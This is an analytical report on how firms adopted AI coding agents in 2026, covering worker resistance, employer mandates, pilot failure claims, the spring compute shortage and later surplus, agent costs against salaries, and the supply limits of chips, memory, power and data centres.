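Some of the anger is directed at colleagues. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, describes "coasters" whose careless AI output frustrates more skilled "builders". In the later JetBrains report, 58% of developers who regularly used AI said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated work. Rejecting a colleague's sloppy change may slow the team's output of code, but the team may well produce more working software as a result.

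Claims of widespread "sabotage" deserve suspicion. Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, reported in 2025 that 31% of employees were sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. Its definition included refusing to use the tools, but a competent employee would also refuse to use a tool that doesn't work.

### Mandates, agreements and bad measures

Some employers now require developers to use AI. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation, and that teams asking for more people must first show why AI couldn't do the work. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said later that year that he had fired engineers who hadn't started using AI coding tools and had no good reason for it.

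Unions have slowed such changes very little, partly because few software developers belong to one. In 2023 the union at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, won an agreement requiring the company to give notice when AI might affect members' work and to bargain over the effects if the union asked. A clause like that can delay a tool by some weeks or months but doesn't forbid it.

A mandate can easily raise use without raising output. At Uber, agents handle more than 70% of pull requests, but as Libnanews points out, pull requests vary widely in size, so this doesn't mean agents write 70% of the code or do 70% of the work. If a manager rewards developers for their volume of code or pull requests, the obvious response is to have agents produce more of both, which gives reviewers more work. Developers were already sceptical of such measures. In JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem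 Report* (2025), 66% either didn't believe or weren't sure that their employer's metrics reflected their real contribution.

### What stops firms

Outside software companies, employees often adopt AI before their employers do. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of American firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 19% of workers at small businesses said employees exploring on their own had mostly driven adoption, while 11% credited the organisation. About one in ten had been offered formal training. We would expect this pattern if managers were hesitant or inattentive, rather than if workers were refusing to use AI.

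If purchasing and security checks delay adoption, firms should start using AI later than they planned. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed (2026), which summarises a paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. Plans have since become more accurate. At the end of 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for the first half of 2025.

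These totals could hide delays at individual firms if others adopted AI without planning to. A firm that knows its lawyers are slow may also allow for that in its plans. But developers have switched tools faster than long approval queues would have allowed. The share using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in May to July, and the share using Codex rose from 3% to 16%. Most employers evidently don't take a year to approve a tool, though a bank may still take that long to approve an agent that can read its payment system.

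Firms give seemingly contradictory reasons for not using AI. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, reports that among European firms that had considered AI but didn't use it, 70% lacked the expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences and only 18% thought it would not be useful. By contrast, Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that among North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI, 63% said it wasn't applicable to their business and just 6% cited a lack of skilled staff.

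Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asked this question only of companies that had considered using AI, while the American survey also asked it of companies that never had. Together, the results plausibly suggest that most non-users have not found a use for AI, and that those that look for one often find that none of their staff can make it work. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* also lists a lack of identified need and limited skills as the most common barriers.

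Firms that call AI "not applicable" are sometimes right, as a small roofing company may have little use for a coding agent. But others lack information. Of the North Carolina firms with no plans to adopt AI, 22% said they knew too little about it, and in the Australian Government's *AI adoption insights*, 19% of small and medium-sized businesses said they didn't know how to use it. Australian businesses with no plans cited low trust more often than low relevance.

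Old systems and poor data matter too, though fewer firms mention them. Among companies with 50 to 249 employees, about 10.5% cited missing expertise, 6.5% missing data and 6.4% incompatible equipment or software, according to *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026). These appear to be shares of all companies of that size. The figures probably understate the problem, because a company tends to discover what its old software can't do only after starting a project.

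Firms can adopt AI without changing how they work. The North Carolina Department of Commerce reported that 63% of the state's AI-using businesses had made no operational changes to support its use, and only 16% had introduced new workflows. This supports the view that reorganisation is the slow part of adoption, at least outside software.

### The 95% of pilots that supposedly fail

The claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They found that 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use.

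The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was 75%. Success required a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit that users or executives had noticed, so a modestly useful tool could count as a failure. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 40% of organisations reported successful use. The sample was small and not random, and the figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are poor evidence about coding agents.

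A 75% failure rate isn't necessarily a bad result either. Suppose a pilot costs $50,000 and one in four leads to a tool that saves $400,000. Four pilots cost $200,000 and return twice that. Pilots are a problem when a company lets the failures run for years, or when a successful one never spreads. Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, says in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that companies began with keen teams and now face much harder work as they try to use AI more widely. Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in the problem of trust, but this account is consistent with official surveys, which show shallow use.

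### When refusing is the right decision

Workers who resist using AI are sometimes right. AI slowed down the experienced developers in METR's early-2025 trial, so a developer on one of those projects who ignored orders to use it would probably have finished sooner. But the tools have improved since, and METR later struggled to recruit developers who were willing to work without them. Developers who still refuse to use AI because of a bad experience in 2025 may now be working much more slowly than they would with it.

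For most small firms, trying AI carries little risk. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 73% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey paid nothing or less than $100 a month. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), 44% of small businesses called AI's financial effect mostly or completely positive, 27% saw no effect and 7.5% called it mostly or completely negative. Owners tend to think well of their own decisions, so the true balance may be less favourable. Still, these figures give little reason to think that firms avoid much waste by not trying AI.

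When an agent does critical work, one mistake can cost more than years of savings. Developers already use AI less for critical services than for prototypes, and that kind of resistance probably prevents more losses than it causes.

### Whether competition removes slow adopters

If AI gave firms a large advantage, firms that are slow to adopt it should be losing customers. More successful firms do use it more. Among small businesses surveyed by PYMNTS, 57% of those with growing revenue used AI frequently, compared with 29% of those with flat revenue, although about nine in ten in each group had tried it. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that AI adoption in Europe was associated with higher labour productivity. But growing firms also have more money and more reason to buy new tools, and neither study can separate that from an effect of AI.

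The advantage may also be too small to drive rivals out of business quickly. Suppose software developers account for 20% of a company's costs and agents let them do 24% more work. The company could produce the same software with about 19% less developer time, saving about 4% of its total costs before paying for the agents. A rival with loyal customers can survive a 4% cost disadvantage for years. Some companies can profit from not using agents, since 23% of the small businesses in the PYMNTS survey had gained customers who wanted a person to do the work.

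New companies are not clearly replacing old ones. In early 2024, young American firms were more likely to use AI than older firms, but when firms were weighted by number of employees, use was highest among the youngest and the oldest. In earlier data, McElheran found that AI was more common among young firms with venture capital, recent innovations and plans to grow, so age alone doesn't explain adoption. On GitHub, younger projects were somewhat more likely to show traces of agents, but adoption rates were similar across project sizes and levels of maturity.

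In Europe, large companies' lead over small ones in AI use grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025, according to AI World. Small firms could catch up if agents become easy enough to use without specialists, which would remove the obstacle European companies cite most. Until then, competition is more likely to drive adoption among software companies, whose rivals already use agents, than among the hospitals, shops and public offices meant to use their software.

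## Whether computing power was scarce in 2026

In spring 2026, many software companies that had adopted agents could not use them as much as they wanted, because the companies running the models were short of chips. The shortage lasted into October for large buyers, but by late November some chip owners were cutting prices to find customers. By then most software companies could get as many agents as they wanted, but they were less sure that heavier use was worth the money.

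### How a shortage shows

Companies that rent out chips by the hour usually post a price and seldom change it, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. When demand rises, the price stays the same and the chips run out. Most chips, measured by value, go to customers on longer, privately negotiated contracts, and those prices tend to move first.

Nvidia H100 chip prices in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* illustrate this. The table's average combines prices from many rental companies, and the ranges cover the middle half of prices.

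| Month | Average price per hour | Rented by the hour | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

There was a shortage that the average alone did not show. Customers could no longer rent an H100 by the hour, and the midpoint of the price range for one-year contracts had risen by 38% since October.

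AI companies that sell subscriptions also have reason to keep prices fixed, since a customer who dislikes an increase can switch to a rival the same day. When these companies run short of chips, they tend to limit each customer's usage or close products that use a lot of computing power, and the service fails if they do neither in time.

### The spring shortage

All of this happened between February and May. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, an April Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, attributed the shortage to the growing use of agents. Traffic through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' programs use its models, rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion in late March. At that pace, traffic would grow six- or sevenfold in a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year.

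Anthropic's service became unreliable. Its API worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for almost 23 hours. Business software companies commonly promise 99.99%, which would allow about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model for the company's agent but switched to OpenAI's because of the outages.

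OpenAI closed its video app Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up other projects because it lacked computing power. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, had raised its prices by more than 20% late in 2025 and begun asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

The price of renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for an hour on the spot market, where customers need no long contract, rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08 in April, according to the data company Ornn. The increase since January was smaller because rents had fallen earlier in the year. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that Blackwell B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter. If $2.75 was that low point, the April price was only about 14% higher than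 in January.

Developers noticed the shortage mainly through new limits on their tools, which The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* lists:

- Anthropic reduced how much Claude subscribers could use on weekday mornings, Pacific time, and temporarily doubled their allowance at quiet hours.
- GitHub introduced new limits for Copilot on 10 April. Developers who reached them had to wait or switch to another model.
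- OpenAI began charging companies for Codex by the token instead of by the message.
- Windsurf, another coding tool, replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas.

Anthropic relaxed its limits after it got more chips, which suggests that the limits came mainly from a lack of chips. In May it rented a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Thubron, in *SpaceX will help power Claude with 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*, reports that Anthropic then doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code and ended the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers. AI companies might still have introduced some of these limits to push heavy users onto more expensive plans.

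The shortage had no obvious effect on the amount of new software. That spring, new iPhone apps were appearing at least twice as fast as before. The gain from agents at Microsoft did shrink in March, as the limits tightened, but that may have been chance. Microsoft also owns GitHub, so it may have protected its own engineers from the limits. A developer who runs out of tokens can also spend the time reviewing what the agent has already written, and at many companies reviewing is what limits output.

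### From shortage to slack

Chip rents kept rising into the autumn. In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported Ornn figures showing that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age and better ones arrive. Also in October, Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, another Wall Street Journal article, described suppliers demanding multi-year contracts and large advance payments.

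Signs of a surplus appeared in November. Sen reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. Anthropic reportedly would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, and SpaceX was offering them to others from early 2027 for about $5 an hour, below the going rate of $6.53. On 30 November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

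NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* (2026) summarises that report. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had just agreed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy, but this is weak evidence because people with surplus chips have the most reason to attend. Ornn's spot price for the B200 fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

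There was firmer evidence in early December that rents were falling. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips had fallen 10% in November, in many cases the first monthly fall it had seen. Six months of such falls would nearly halve rents, but a single month can't establish a trend. Brokers said in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some start-ups had committed to more servers than they turned out to need.

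Musk replied to SemiAnalysis that rents were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and for work that doesn't need a fast network, while large, well-connected blocks were becoming more expensive. SpaceX rents out chips and benefits if customers believe this. But Musk also publicly asked to rent GB300 chips that were already running, which suggests that he didn't have plenty of spare capacity. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, whereas running a coding agent usually takes one rack or less. The market for small blocks, where rents fell, is therefore more relevant to software production.

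Some analysts doubt that the market is collapsing. New Street Research argued that SpaceX had merely brought small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*. The 50,000 chips are also a small part of Anthropic's business with SpaceX. At $5 an hour each, they would bring in about $180 million a month, whereas Anthropic is due to pay $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything in their agreements. But IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* reports that Anthropic can cancel at 90 days' notice after early 2027, so those payments aren't guaranteed.

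Other suppliers still had more orders than they could fill. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, said demand exceeded supply and forecast revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027, Fakti.bg reports. The chip rental company IREN told investors in November that a leading AI developer had agreed to pay twice the original price for H100 chips, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Orders may overstate demand, though. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that several chipmakers were counting on the same few customers to buy their output.

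Part of the slack came from new supply. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI's total computing power in December 2025. Another part probably came from customers releasing chips they had held onto during the shortage. In the spring, customers who had rented chips by the hour kept them because they feared they wouldn't get them back, and others signed contracts for more chips than they needed. When such customers stop worrying, their spare chips return to the market at the same time, and prices can fall even if total use is still growing.

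### Which prices can be compared

The price of renting the same chip can differ more than threefold between sellers and types of contract. The table lists several prices for Blackwell chips. The Silicon Data figures come from *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026).

| Price | Date | Per chip and hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn's spot index | February to April 2026 | $2.75, rising to $4.08 |
| Amazon's spot offers for the B200 | Spring 2026 | $14 |
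| Silicon Data's B200 index | January to August 2026 | Just under $5, rising to $5.50–5.80 |
| SpaceX's asking price for small clusters | November 2026 | $15–15.50, falling to $10–12 |

SpaceX's reduced price can be compared only with SpaceX's own earlier price. It is still more than twice Ornn's April price, but this doesn't mean that rents more than doubled, because a small customer who wanted chips immediately was already paying $14 at Amazon in the spring.

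Measures of H100 rental prices can disagree even on whether prices rose or fell. In the first quarter of 2026, rents fell by up to 23% in Ornn's figures and stayed level in SemiAnalysis's average, while the price of one-year contracts rose by about a third. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions with smaller cloud companies, while the median advertised price was $3.53. In December, S&P Global Energy began publishing standardised daily prices because buyers found the existing ones hard to compare.

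Comparisons within one company's data are safer. Ornn's $6.53 for an H200 in late November was 60% more than its April price for a newer and faster Blackwell chip. SemiAnalysis found that prices for one-year H100 contracts had risen 60% in the year to October, and a 10% fall would still leave them above their March level. So although chips were easier to find than in spring, November's decline undid only a small part of the year's price increase.

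### What agents cost beside salaries

Companies that use coding agents usually buy tokens or subscriptions rather than rent chips themselves, and in 2026 many spent far more than they had planned. Rodrigo Madanes of the consultancy EY told IT Brew that many organisations were using up their annual token budgets within two to three months, four to six times as fast as planned. Salesforce's first budget for coding agents was an "almost absurd underestimate", according to Newcomer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ Starts to Fade as Companies Eye Agentic Coding Costs*. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible, which some employers had encouraged with leaderboards.

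By summer companies were asking what they got for the money, and some had begun to restrict use. Silicon Data's index of token spending nearly doubled between December and May, then fell by almost 20% by early July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026). The index combines prices and usage, so it would fall if customers either moved to cheaper models or used AI less. According to *Is CoreWeave’s Very Bad Week The Beginning Of The End*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, AI spending barely grew in August and September because token prices fell faster than use rose. Companies apparently kept using more AI but looked for ways to pay less for it.

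Apple's reported allowance of up to $300 a day for some engineers would come to as much as $66,000 over a year of 220 working days. That is about half of what the median American software developer earned in May 2024, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at about $133,000. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a researcher would use $528,000 of AI over the same working year, about four times the median developer's salary.

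Whether agents are worth their cost depends on how much more valuable they make the developer's work. Suppose a developer costs an employer $180,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, and produces work worth the same amount. Agents that cost $66,000 a year must make that work 37% more valuable to break even. Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests with agents. If each pull request was worth as much as before, the gain would be $43,200 a year, enough to cover about $196 a day in spending on agents. To cover $2,400 a day, the developer's work would have to become nearly four times as valuable.

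These sums don't show that Apple or OpenAI is wasting money. Their engineers are paid more than the median and presumably produce more, and agents have improved since Microsoft's engineers tried them. OpenAI also doesn't pay list prices for its own models. The real cost of its researchers' use depends on how scarce chips are. OpenAI loses roughly the list price if it has to turn customers away to serve its researchers, but little more than the cost of electricity if the chips would otherwise be idle.

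SemiAnalysis is much more optimistic about the return, arguing in the spring that AI tools can be worth ten times what they cost. It also argued that at returns of five to ten times the cost, rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. Returns may be that high at SemiAnalysis itself, whose analysts use agents heavily. But a manager confident of getting five dollars back for each dollar spent would have no reason to limit spending. The limits suggest that typical returns were lower, or that managers couldn't tell what they were. Both are plausible, since more code often led to few extra releases.

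### Who was short of what

In the spring, OpenAI and Anthropic lacked chips more than money. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, went to xAI's offices in late March to negotiate for computing power, and Anthropic later agreed to a deal worth up to $45 billion with xAI's owner, who had often criticised it. Other companies owned some of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. *Meta money grab is a plea to investors* (Hoffman, 2026) describes how Meta considered giving some to Anthropic, decided against it, and in July was preparing to sell spare capacity to outside customers. With more chips, Anthropic could have sold more agent work immediately, as the end of its peak-hour limits in May confirmed.

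For start-ups, contract terms were often a bigger problem than the hourly price. One company backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator needed 120 chips for two months in 2025 and couldn't find a suitable contract. At the $2.74 an hour that H100s cost in October 2026, two months would cost about $480,000. A three-year contract for the same chips would cost $8.6 million, and suppliers often wanted as much as 30% of that, or $2.6 million, in advance. The start-up could afford the computing it needed, but a contract like that might have bankrupted it. Falling prices for small blocks should help such companies most, especially if suppliers also return to shorter contracts.

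Most software companies never dealt with the chip market. In the spring, their developers sometimes had to wait for usage limits to reset, and outages disrupted products built on Claude. By the second half of the year, any company willing to pay by the token could generally have agents do more work than its staff could check. More chips would help such a company mainly by making tokens cheaper, which matters if it has tasks that would become worth doing at, say, half the price. If its managers can't tell whether the tokens they bought produced anything useful, lower prices will reduce the bill but won't help them find out.

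## Whether chips, power and data centres can be built fast enough

The chips that eased the shortage in late 2026 came from factories begun years earlier. Further growth depends on new chip factories, memory, data centres and electricity, and some of these take five years to build. Chips and memory will probably limit growth until about 2029. A lack of electricity delays individual data centres, but their developers have more ways round that problem.

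Supply has grown quickly so far. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed a little further since, but the difference isn't statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

### Chips and packaging

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It is building 13 chip and packaging factories in Taiwan and will invest another $100 billion in Arizona.

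This money will add little to supply for several years. SemiWiki quoted TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A factory started in July 2026 would therefore reach full output between mid-2029 and mid-2031.

Until then, growth has to come mainly from factories already under construction. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists new plants that should start volume production in Taiwan in early 2027, in Arizona later that year and in Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting older production lines to newer chips, which is faster than building new ones. Even so, TechSoda expects supply to stay tight for three years.

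Packaging joins the processor to its memory so data can move quickly between them. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was still short of both advanced chip and packaging capacity in September. But packaging can expand faster than chip production. *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware) gives industry estimates of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gave a slightly lower target. If TSMC reaches 227,000, each wafer needs to provide only about 17% more computing power for total output to grow 2.5-fold.

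Testing could still slow chip production. A Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as an older Hopper chip, and a Rubin chip could take seven times as long as a Hopper. TSMC would then need roughly twice as many testing machines to ship the same number of Rubin chips as Blackwell chips.

### Memory

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK hynix, a leading South Korean maker, said in October that its HBM and other working memory (DRAM) were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. Signed long-term contracts cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest of the claim relies on orders still under negotiation, which customers could drop.

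董 reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that customers want more than twice as much memory as SK hynix can supply, and that the company expects the shortage to last until 2030. Customers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, so this figure may overstate real demand. But SK hynix's operating profit was about 80% of its third-quarter revenue, which would be hard for a memory maker to achieve if buyers had alternatives.

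Memory output also grows much more slowly than AI computing. SK hynix expects suppliers to meet about 25% more DRAM demand in 2027. If AI used a third of all DRAM today and took the whole increase, its supply would grow by 75%, while sales of AI computing power have been growing by 150% a year. To sustain that pace, AI companies would have to take memory from phones and PCs or use less per unit of computing.

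Some memory buyers reportedly plan to use less memory per processor by switching from stacks of 12 chips to stacks of 8. A manufacturer can make 10 tall stacks or 15 short ones from 120 memory chips, so the same supply is enough for 50% more processors. Each processor would have a third less memory if the chips' capacity stayed the same, but SK hynix says higher-capacity chips will make up for much of the loss.

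This change would limit coding agents more than most other uses, because they need memory to keep their long contexts. Shorter stacks could therefore raise the number of AI chips sold by more than the number of agents they can run.

Alderson, a software developer, argued in early 2026 that memory would cap AI infrastructure at about 15 gigawatts until 2027. If the 15 gigawatts referred to all AI infrastructure, the figure was too low, because Epoch AI put AI's worldwide power use at tens of gigawatts in July.

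### Servers, buildings and the grid

Chips also need servers, networks and data centres. Agents run tests and other ordinary programs, which increases demand for conventional processors, and TSMC makes most of those too. Fakti.bg reports that Coherent, which makes optical parts that carry data between servers, has sold nearly all its capacity for 2027.

Buildings are rarely the slowest part. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that Microsoft invested about $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because other companies delivered computing facilities late. Microsoft's Azure cloud business still grew by 48%.

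A site also needs a connection to the grid. In the United States, the developer applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations could serve the site on the day of highest demand. If they couldn't, the site has to wait for new ones. Applications wait in a queue, and when one developer withdraws, the utility may have to repeat its studies for the projects further back. Many developers apply in several places and build in only one, which lengthens the queues.

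New power stations have to go through a similar process. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that developers of American plants completed in 2023 had typically applied for a connection almost five years earlier. Equipment is scarce too. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for a large transformer, which changes the voltage of the supply, at about two and a half years. By the end of that year the turbine maker GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of gas turbines, stretching into 2029.

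| Step | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New chip factory, to full output | 3 to 5 years | C.C. Wei, in SemiWiki |
| Packaging tools | Up to 8 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Memory, for a buyer without a contract | 3 years or more | SK hynix, in Korea JoongAng Daily |
| Optical parts for servers | About a year | Fakti.bg |
| Data centre building | Under 2 years for the largest sites | Epoch AI |
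| Large transformer | About 2.5 years (2025) | Wood Mackenzie |
| Gas turbine | About 3 years (late 2025) | GE Vernova |
| New power station's grid connection | Nearly 5 years (completed in 2023) | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |

The longest waits, for a chip factory and for a new power station on the grid, are about equal. But a data centre developer can avoid waiting for the power station by generating power on site. SpaceX's Colossus data centre in Memphis, for example, used dozens of gas turbines, many of them on trailers, before its grid connection was complete. Chipmakers have no similar alternative, because advanced chips require an advanced factory.

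On-site power usually costs more, but the extra cost is small compared with the cost of idle chips. Chips that draw a gigawatt cost about $35 billion. If they last five years, each month of delay wastes nearly $600 million of their value. A gigawatt of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $44 million a month, so a developer could pay several times the normal price and still lose less money than by waiting.

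### Whether electricity is scarce enough to matter

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 in 2030. The increase is roughly the output of 60 one-gigawatt power stations running constantly. It would be manageable if it were spread around the world, but data centres cluster in a few regions.

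In December 2025, PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states and Washington, DC, secured 6.6 gigawatts less generating capacity for 2027–28 than its target. It attributed nearly all of the growth in expected demand to data centres. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. The Irish grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in 2021. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections again, provided that the data centres supply generation or storage to match their demand.

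Chip companies say the supply of chips is a bigger limit than power. TSMC said in January 2026 that its largest cloud customers had planned their power five or six years earlier and that wafers were now the main bottleneck, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. SK hynix expects the power that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027. However, both companies sell the chips they describe as scarce, and the secured power may arrive late. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* summarises a similar argument by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year through gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades.

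Plentiful electricity evidently can't make up for a shortage of chips. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but can't freely buy the best American chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

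### What one gigawatt can produce

A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips uses about 130 kilowatts, or 162.5 kilowatts if cooling and losses in the power equipment add 25%. At that rate, a site drawing one gigawatt from the grid can run about 6,150 racks, or 443,000 chips. Using Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 output tokens a second per rack for short inputs, the site would produce about 2.5 billion tokens a second.

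The table is based on the assumption that longer inputs reduce this output as much as they reduce Epoch AI's world totals. It compares the result with Epoch AI's low and high estimates of developers' demand, which are 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

| Input per request | Site's output per second | Sites needed for 200 million | Sites needed for 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2.5 billion | 0.1 | 1.6 |
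| 25,000 tokens | 740 million | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| 128,000 tokens | 62 million | 3.3 | 65 |

So a single site could meet the low estimate, unless most requests were very long. For scale, Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have five or six gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026.

A real site might produce less. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.1 gigawatts of electrical capacity and the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. A GB200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the site in the example would equal 1.1 million H100s. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, which provide a little under 60% as much computing power per watt as the example site.

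### Local opposition

Residents object to data centres because they fear higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise, pollution from generators and the loss of farmland, and they point out that finished sites employ few people. According to the research group Data Center Watch, opponents blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed $46 billion more between May 2024 and March 2025. The blocked projects were worth about 7% of what the four largest cloud and internet companies invested in 2024, although developers would have spread the cost over several years.

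When a city blocks a data centre, the developer may move the project instead of cancelling it. In August 2025 Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents protested about the water and power it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.

Some places have temporarily stopped all new data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and in early 2026 legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed statewide ones. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for land and electricity, and reopened applications in 2022 with strict efficiency rules. Many developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead.

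A town's moratorium therefore has little effect on the world's supply of computing power. A ban across several large states would have more, because developers could not easily find other sites with enough power. On-site gas turbines can also turn a dispute about the grid into one about air quality, as happened in Memphis, where civil rights and environmental groups opposed the turbines at the Colossus data centre.

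### Paying for it

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts investment by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. These four companies and Oracle invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in, according to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*.

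Epoch AI had projected that spending would overtake cash flow at about this time, because spending was growing by 70% a year and cash flow by 23%. If both continued at those rates, the five companies would need about $370 billion from savings, borrowing or new shares in the following year. Forecasts cited by The Next Web (2026) imply a smaller gap, with annual spending rising by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and cash flow by roughly $340 billion.

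The five can borrow a lot because they remain very profitable. They issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The rating agency S&P expects the largest cloud companies to spend more than they bring in until at least 2027, and their cash flow to recover by 2029. So a lack of money is unlikely to stop them soon, but their spending can't keep growing by 70% a year for long.

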